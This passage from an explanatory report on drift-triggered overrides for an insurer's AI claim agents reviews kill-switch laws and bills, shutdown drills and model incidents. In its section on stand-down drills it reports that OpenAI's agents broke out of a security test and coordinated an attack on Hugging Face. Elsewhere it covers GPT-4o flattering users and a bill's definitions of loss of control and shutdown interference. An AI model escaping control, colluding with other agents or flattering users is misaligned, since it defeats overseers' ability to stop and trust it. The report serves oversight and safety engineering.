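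- **Article 15** requires suitable and consistent accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider has to state the accuracy level in the instructions, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to make the system robust.
- **Article 26** applies to the organisation that uses the system. It has to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that use according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

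These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, the insurer's system probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for storm damage.

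None of the three articles sets a numerical limit on drift. The accuracy level in Article 15 comes closest, but the provider chooses the figure. The articles also require that a person be able to stop the system, but they don't require an automatic stop.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. This fits a drift-triggered override well. The framework also mentions recovery and change management, but it explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so it sets no drift threshold.

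According to Gulf News, the interim advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026 recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks need, using several layers of protection, and watching for attempts to gain wider access. The same article reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order doesn't yet require companies to install anything. The article mentions no drift threshold in either document.

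Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills since July 2026, none of which is law. This summary draws on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* and News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026):

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
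| AI Kill Switch Act | Require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to | Before the House since July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch in advanced models, under the developer's control | One senator's objection blocked fast passage on September 16; a House bill with the same name followed on September 24 |
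| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST develop standards for finding and controlling agents | Before the House since September 15 |
| Frontier Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Before the House since July |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for drift. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training and development used more than $100 million worth of computing, so it would apply to some of the insurer's possible suppliers but not to the insurer. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, such as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. At $20,000 of damage a day, the insurer's altered model would take almost 14 years to reach that amount.

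Interference with a shutdown also counts as an incident, as does a "loss of control", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. One example in the bill is a model that acts against instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define. A regulator might try to classify severe drift as a loss of control, but an agent that misreads a decimal point isn't obviously pursuing a different goal.

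As a counterpart to the insurer's choice of actions, the bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures: slowing a model down, disabling one capability, moving work to a backup or an earlier version, or shutting the model down. The bill has much less detail on restarts, and it sets no tests that a model must pass before it returns to service. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to court.

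### Arguments over mandatory shutoffs

Supporters argue that companies can't be trusted to build shutoffs on their own. Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, said that unauthorised hacks by advanced models made it urgent to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The figure also concerns companies that use AI, while the bill covers only large providers. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, told ITPro that a mandatory switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of on suppliers' promises.

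Senator Rand Paul, who objected to the Emergency Button bill, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. The revenue and computing limits in the AI Kill Switch Act largely address this concern for small developers, but not for a clinic or insurer whose product runs on a large supplier's model, because the product would stop working when the model did. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch without clear standards could disrupt businesses overnight, though he also thinks clear rules could make companies more willing to adopt AI.

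Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with an incident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. The bill supports his doubt about speed, because the Secretary has to consult two other senior officials and determine that an incident has already happened before issuing an order. His warning about minimum standards is harder to assess, because it depends on how much companies would do without a law.

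The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The same article reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that disclosure, which seems unfair given the dates. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the OpenAI incident that made it seem urgent.

Other critics doubt that a single switch can work. A supplier can't switch off copies of a model that other people run on their own machines. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill partly because blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop anyone from building or misusing them abroad, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. The article, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies should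 instead be able to revoke one agent's access without shutting down everything else. It also says that EU law contains no red button. That is true of Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models, but not of Article 14.

Much of this disagreement is about the government's power to order a shutdown. The case for requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems is stronger, because that ability is useful whoever makes the decision. Targeted controls like ThoughtSpot's are one way to provide it. Neither requirement would catch the insurer's wrong payments, which are far too small for a national emergency power. But a government order could still take away the model the insurer's agents run on, perhaps with little notice, and the insurer would then need the same tested fallback it needs when its own override trips.

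## Testing the override before it is needed

The insurer has designed every part of its override, but nobody has yet seen the parts work together. It can test them in four steps, leaving the riskiest until last:

| Step | What the insurer does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Feeds old claims to the trip rule | False trips |
| 2. Planted drift | Adds known errors of several sizes to the replay | Detection delay and missed trips |
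| 3. Silent running | Connects the trip rule to live claims, but not to the controls that stop payments | False trips on live claims, and delays in the data |
| 4. Drill | Stops real work | Time to a complete stop, work left inconsistent, and fallback performance |

### Replaying old claims

A year's records contain 146,000 graded claims. If the approved model ran all year, any trip during a replay of those records is false. The insurer set its cumulative sum test to allow about one false trip a year, so the replay should produce very few.

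A one-year replay with no false trips is weaker evidence of a low false-trip rate than it looks, because about 5% of years would have none even if the true rate were three a year. Engineers can get more evidence by building a thousand artificial years from randomly drawn graded claims, but this scatters storm claims across the calendar, whereas a real storm puts them all in one week. If the real year produces several trips and the artificial years average one, errors probably arrive in clusters, and the threshold is too low to allow for them.

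### Planting drift of known sizes

Next, engineers corrupt some of the replayed claims. If they multiply the reading agent's figure by ten on a random 1% of claims, wrong payments rise from 0.5% to about 1.5%. They should repeat this at least 100 times for each of several sizes of drift and compare the delays with the calculated ones, such as 2.1 days when 1.5% of payments are wrong and 0.7 days when 3% are.

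Engineers should plant the errors in the reading agent's output, because adding them to the final count of wrong payments tests only the arithmetic and not whether the grading model notices them. If the grading model recognised only half of all wrong payments, a true rate of 1.5% would look like 0.75%, and the average delay before the override triggers would grow from 2.1 days to about 25.

The slowest runs matter as well as the average. At a true rate of 1.5%, about one run in 20 takes five days or longer, and by then complaints would have revealed the problem anyway.

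The planted errors should also differ in kind. Some runs could confine them to Spanish claims, and others could replace misread amounts with wrong coverage decisions, which a grader may find harder to spot. A few runs should contain a harmless change, such as reworded letters, to check that it does not trigger the override.

### Running the trip rule without letting it act

In the third step, the trip rule receives live claims and records when it would have stopped the system. Staff then investigate whether each trip was correct. Live operation includes problems that a tidy replay leaves out, such as late grades, missing records and silent updates to the grading model. The insurer should also measure how long each grade takes to reach the trip rule, because that time adds to the detection delay.

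Three months without a false trip would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one a month or more, which would cost at least $240,000 a year. It wouldn't confirm the target of one a year, because a rule that averages two a year would still have a 61% chance of no false trips in three months.

The override can't protect anyone while it is disconnected. Each recorded trip should therefore alert a person who can press the manual stop button.

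### Stopping real work

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a November 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, calls for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has ceased all activity. The article also argues for testing agents as a team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing agents one at a time could have missed this coordination.

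Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for broadband companies that the insurer could easily adapt:

1. Ask a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a notification that is still pending and an account update that is waiting in a queue.
2. Withdraw the agent's permission halfway through.
3. Check independently that the queued actions stopped, that the credentials no longer work, that any tasks the agent delegated have ended, and that the logs recorded everything.

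Both articles argue for drills but report no results from them. The insurer could run its first drill on a copy of its system connected to a dummy bank, then run another by stopping live claims during a quiet hour.

**Time to a complete stop** runs from the trip to the last action that takes effect outside the system. The insurer should take the end time from the bank's records and the mail server because, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, connected services may still be processing earlier instructions when the dashboard shows no activity. If the stop takes ten minutes, about 70 more payments will go out. At an error rate of 1.5%, about one of them will be wrong, far fewer than the 210 extra wrong payments that accumulate before the override trips. But if a fault attached a stranger's medical report to every payment letter, about 70 more reports would leak in the same ten minutes.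 The insurer should base its target time on the most harmful action its agents can take.

**Work left inconsistent** is the number of claims on which the insurer's records and the bank's disagree. About 42 claims will be in progress when the drill begins, and each should end up either paid once in both sets of records or unpaid in both. Few of the 42 will have reached the payment agent, so a drill at a random moment may not interrupt any payments. Engineers should deliberately cut the connection after a payment is sent but before it is confirmed, then record how long staff take to find out what happened.

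**Fallback performance** covers capacity and accuracy, which need separate tests. An hour at full load tests capacity, but its roughly 417 claims are too few to measure accuracy well. A fallback with a 0.8% error rate would make about three wrong payments in that hour, and one with a 1.5% error rate would make about six. The hundred claims a day that the insurer already sends to its fallback are a better test of accuracy because they add up to 36,500 a year.

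The drill should finish with the staged restart, including the signatures. This can reveal, before a real emergency, that only one person can approve a restart and that person may be unreachable.

### How little a few successful drills prove

Suppose the override works in all 30 of the insurer's first 30 drills. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

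(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

An override that fails almost one time in ten would still have a 5% chance of passing all 30 drills, so a perfect record can't quite rule out a failure rate that high. More generally, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a failure, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

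| Drills without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |

If one of 30 drills fails, the highest plausible failure rate rises to about 15%. The failed drill may still be the most useful one, because it gives engineers a specific fault to repair.

The calculation also assumes that drills resemble emergencies. Thirty drills on Tuesday mornings, with engineers waiting at their desks, are weak evidence of how the override would work on a Saturday night. Earlier drills also become less relevant when the system changes. If the insurer runs one drill a month, it will probably have replaced a model or rewritten part of the orchestrator long before it reaches 30.

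A team can run more trials by testing the parts of the override separately. For example, a program could revoke the payment agent's credential on a test copy 300 times in one night. If every revocation worked, the failure rate for that part would probably be below 1% under those conditions. Full drills could then concentrate on what a program can't rehearse, such as the staff, the real bank and the handover to the fallback.

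### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published accounts of model changes that went wrong in 2025. None describes an override like the insurer's, so any judgement about what could have triggered one is an inference.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

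The update did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It doesn't say what share of conversations the update affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's total audience as 500 million people a week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the flattering model was in use, at least for some people, for about five days.

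A paired comparison could probably have triggered an override before OpenAI launched the update, though this is an inference. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same prompts from users with false beliefs or reckless plans, and counted how often each version agreed with the user. The company had already discussed the risk of flattery, so it had a reason to include this test. An override triggered by user ratings would probably have failed, because the ratings favoured the update.

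The insurer would have the same problem if it relied on customer satisfaction, because policyholders who receive too much money rarely complain. It should therefore include some overpayments in its planted drift. It should also test each update as a whole, since testing the changes one at a time can miss a fault they cause together.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

The three faults already mentioned in Anthropic's serving software overlapped during August and September 2025:

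| Fault | Started | Known reach | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25 | Two Opus models and Sonnet 4, share not published | September 2 |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of words | Around August 25 | Confirmed only for Haiku 3.5, share not published | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

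The 0.8% figure understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding product, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more severely, because after one request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go to the same server.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the decline in output quality partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On September 12, Anthropic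 told users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and taken measures against each.

Each fault would probably have needed its own measurement (again, this is inference):

- **Wrong characters:** A count of Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions could have tripped quickly, because the normal rate is close to zero. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.
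- **Wrong servers:** A single overall error rate would have hidden this fault. Suppose 1% of correctly routed requests and 10% of misrouted ones produced a bad answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.07%. A program that compared each request with the type of server that received it could have found the fault from the routing logs, without grading any answers.
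- **Compiler bug:** This is the hardest to detect, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Replaying requests on different hardware might have exposed it, since the faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The compiler bug had also caused no visible trouble for months because a workaround from December 2024 happened to hide it. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The insurer should therefore rerun its tests after repairs as well as updates. To imitate the routing fault, it could plant errors on a single server that handles less than 1% of its claims.

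### xAI's altered Grok prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, misbehaved twice in 2025 after changes to its instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that the change was unauthorised and bypassed its review process. xAI doesn't list any tests the change passed or say how many replies it affected. Users noticed the fault, which lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

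Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. After the May incident, the company promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that runs before the language model added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

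*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces what appears to be xAI's full statement, and its wording largely matches the passages Engadget quotes. In it, xAI lists the tests that normally precede a release, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but doesn't say whether this update went through them or what share of replies was affected. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, and xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the offensive replies.

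The simplest check for both incidents would have been to compare the approved prompt with the full text the model received. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because xAI traced both faults to changed instructions. The comparison needs no sample of replies, so it could have triggered the override within minutes. It has to examine the final text because, in July, a program added the old instructions before the prompt reached the model. It also has to run under a separate login, or the person who changes the prompt could change the approved copy too.

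Counting replies that mentioned South Africa, or that a hate-speech filter flagged, might have worked as a second check. In July, it could have shortened the hours it took staff to notice the problem, and an automatic halt could have eliminated the further hours before the shutdown. xAI hasn't published enough data to estimate how quickly the count would have reached an alert threshold.

The insurer can plant this kind of fault by adding a paragraph from an old prompt to the reading agent's instructions. The override should stop payments before any claim reaches a grader.

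### Repaired and withheld updates in 2026

The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 are the closest recent parallel, because Anthropic eventually reversed or repaired all three:

| Change | What testing showed before release | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Slightly lower quality and much shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | No fault, despite code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | March 26 to April 10 |
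| Limit on the length of answers | No decline in several weeks of internal tests | April 16 to April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic says each change reached a different part of its traffic, but doesn't give the share of users affected.

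The accounts suggest a different lesson for each change, though these are again inferences. Anthropic's measurements correctly predicted that the change in reasoning effort would slightly reduce quality, but the company misjudged how much loss its users would accept, so a better drift measure wouldn't have helped. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored text, so a rise in computing costs for resumed sessions might have triggered an alarm before anyone could show that the answers were worse. The evaluation that later exposed the 3% drop from the length limit could presumably have done so before release.

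Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every system prompt change, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the exact version that customers receive. The last measure also applies to the insurer's drills, because a drill on a test version with different settings may miss a fault in the version that pays claims.

OpenAI made a different choice in October 2026, when it released an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, despite worse results in its own tests. The update was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering. The updated model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on a mental health test also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about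 0.97, so if the old score was equally uncertain, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. An override might therefore have tripped if its baseline was the previous version, but it would not have if its baseline was the August model. OpenAI had already found the drift, so the decision to trip would have depended on the choice of baseline and how much loss was acceptable.

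Testing can also stop a model before any customer uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Automatic rollback at Uber

Companies usually find faults much faster when software returns errors instead of bad answers. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI deployed faulty code that caused requests to fail. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search function, and that the company quickly rolled the code back. The flattering version of GPT-4o returned valid responses, and removing it took days.

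Uber has automated this kind of rollback for its machine-learning models, which make more than 15 million predictions a second at peak times. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the sequence:

1. Engineers test a new model on past data.
2. In a shadow test, the new model receives the same live inputs as the current one, and software compares their predictions without showing the new ones to users. By the time of the post, more than 75% of critical online uses had this test.
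3. The new model starts to handle a small share of real traffic.
4. If error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold, software restores the last version known to work.

Uber also monitors predictions, for example by tracking the distribution of scores, and can raise alerts or, in high-risk cases, stop a model from going further. But the automatic rollback in step 4 responds to technical measures, which would probably have missed most of the faults at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and would also miss the insurer's wrong payments. Uber acknowledges that language models and agents also need measures of behaviour, such as how often they invent facts or break a policy.

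The company says faults that used to persist for days are now found within hours. It doesn't report how often the rollback has been triggered, how often that was a mistake, or how long the rollback takes. The insurer can copy the sequence but will have to measure those figures itself.

Large companies can also rule out small losses more easily. In an older post on releasing app features, Uber calculated that it needed about 18,000 users to be 90% confident that a typical measure hadn't worsened by more than 3%. An insurer that grades 400 claims a day would take 45 days to reach that number.

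Uber gives teams a safety score that combines the share of models evaluated in the past 30 days, the share of releases with a shadow test, the amount of code covered by automated tests, and the share of models with active monitoring. A team could score well without ever having practised a rollback. If the insurer adopts a similar score, it should add the date of its last full drill, how long that drill took to stop all payments, and how many claims it left inconsistent.
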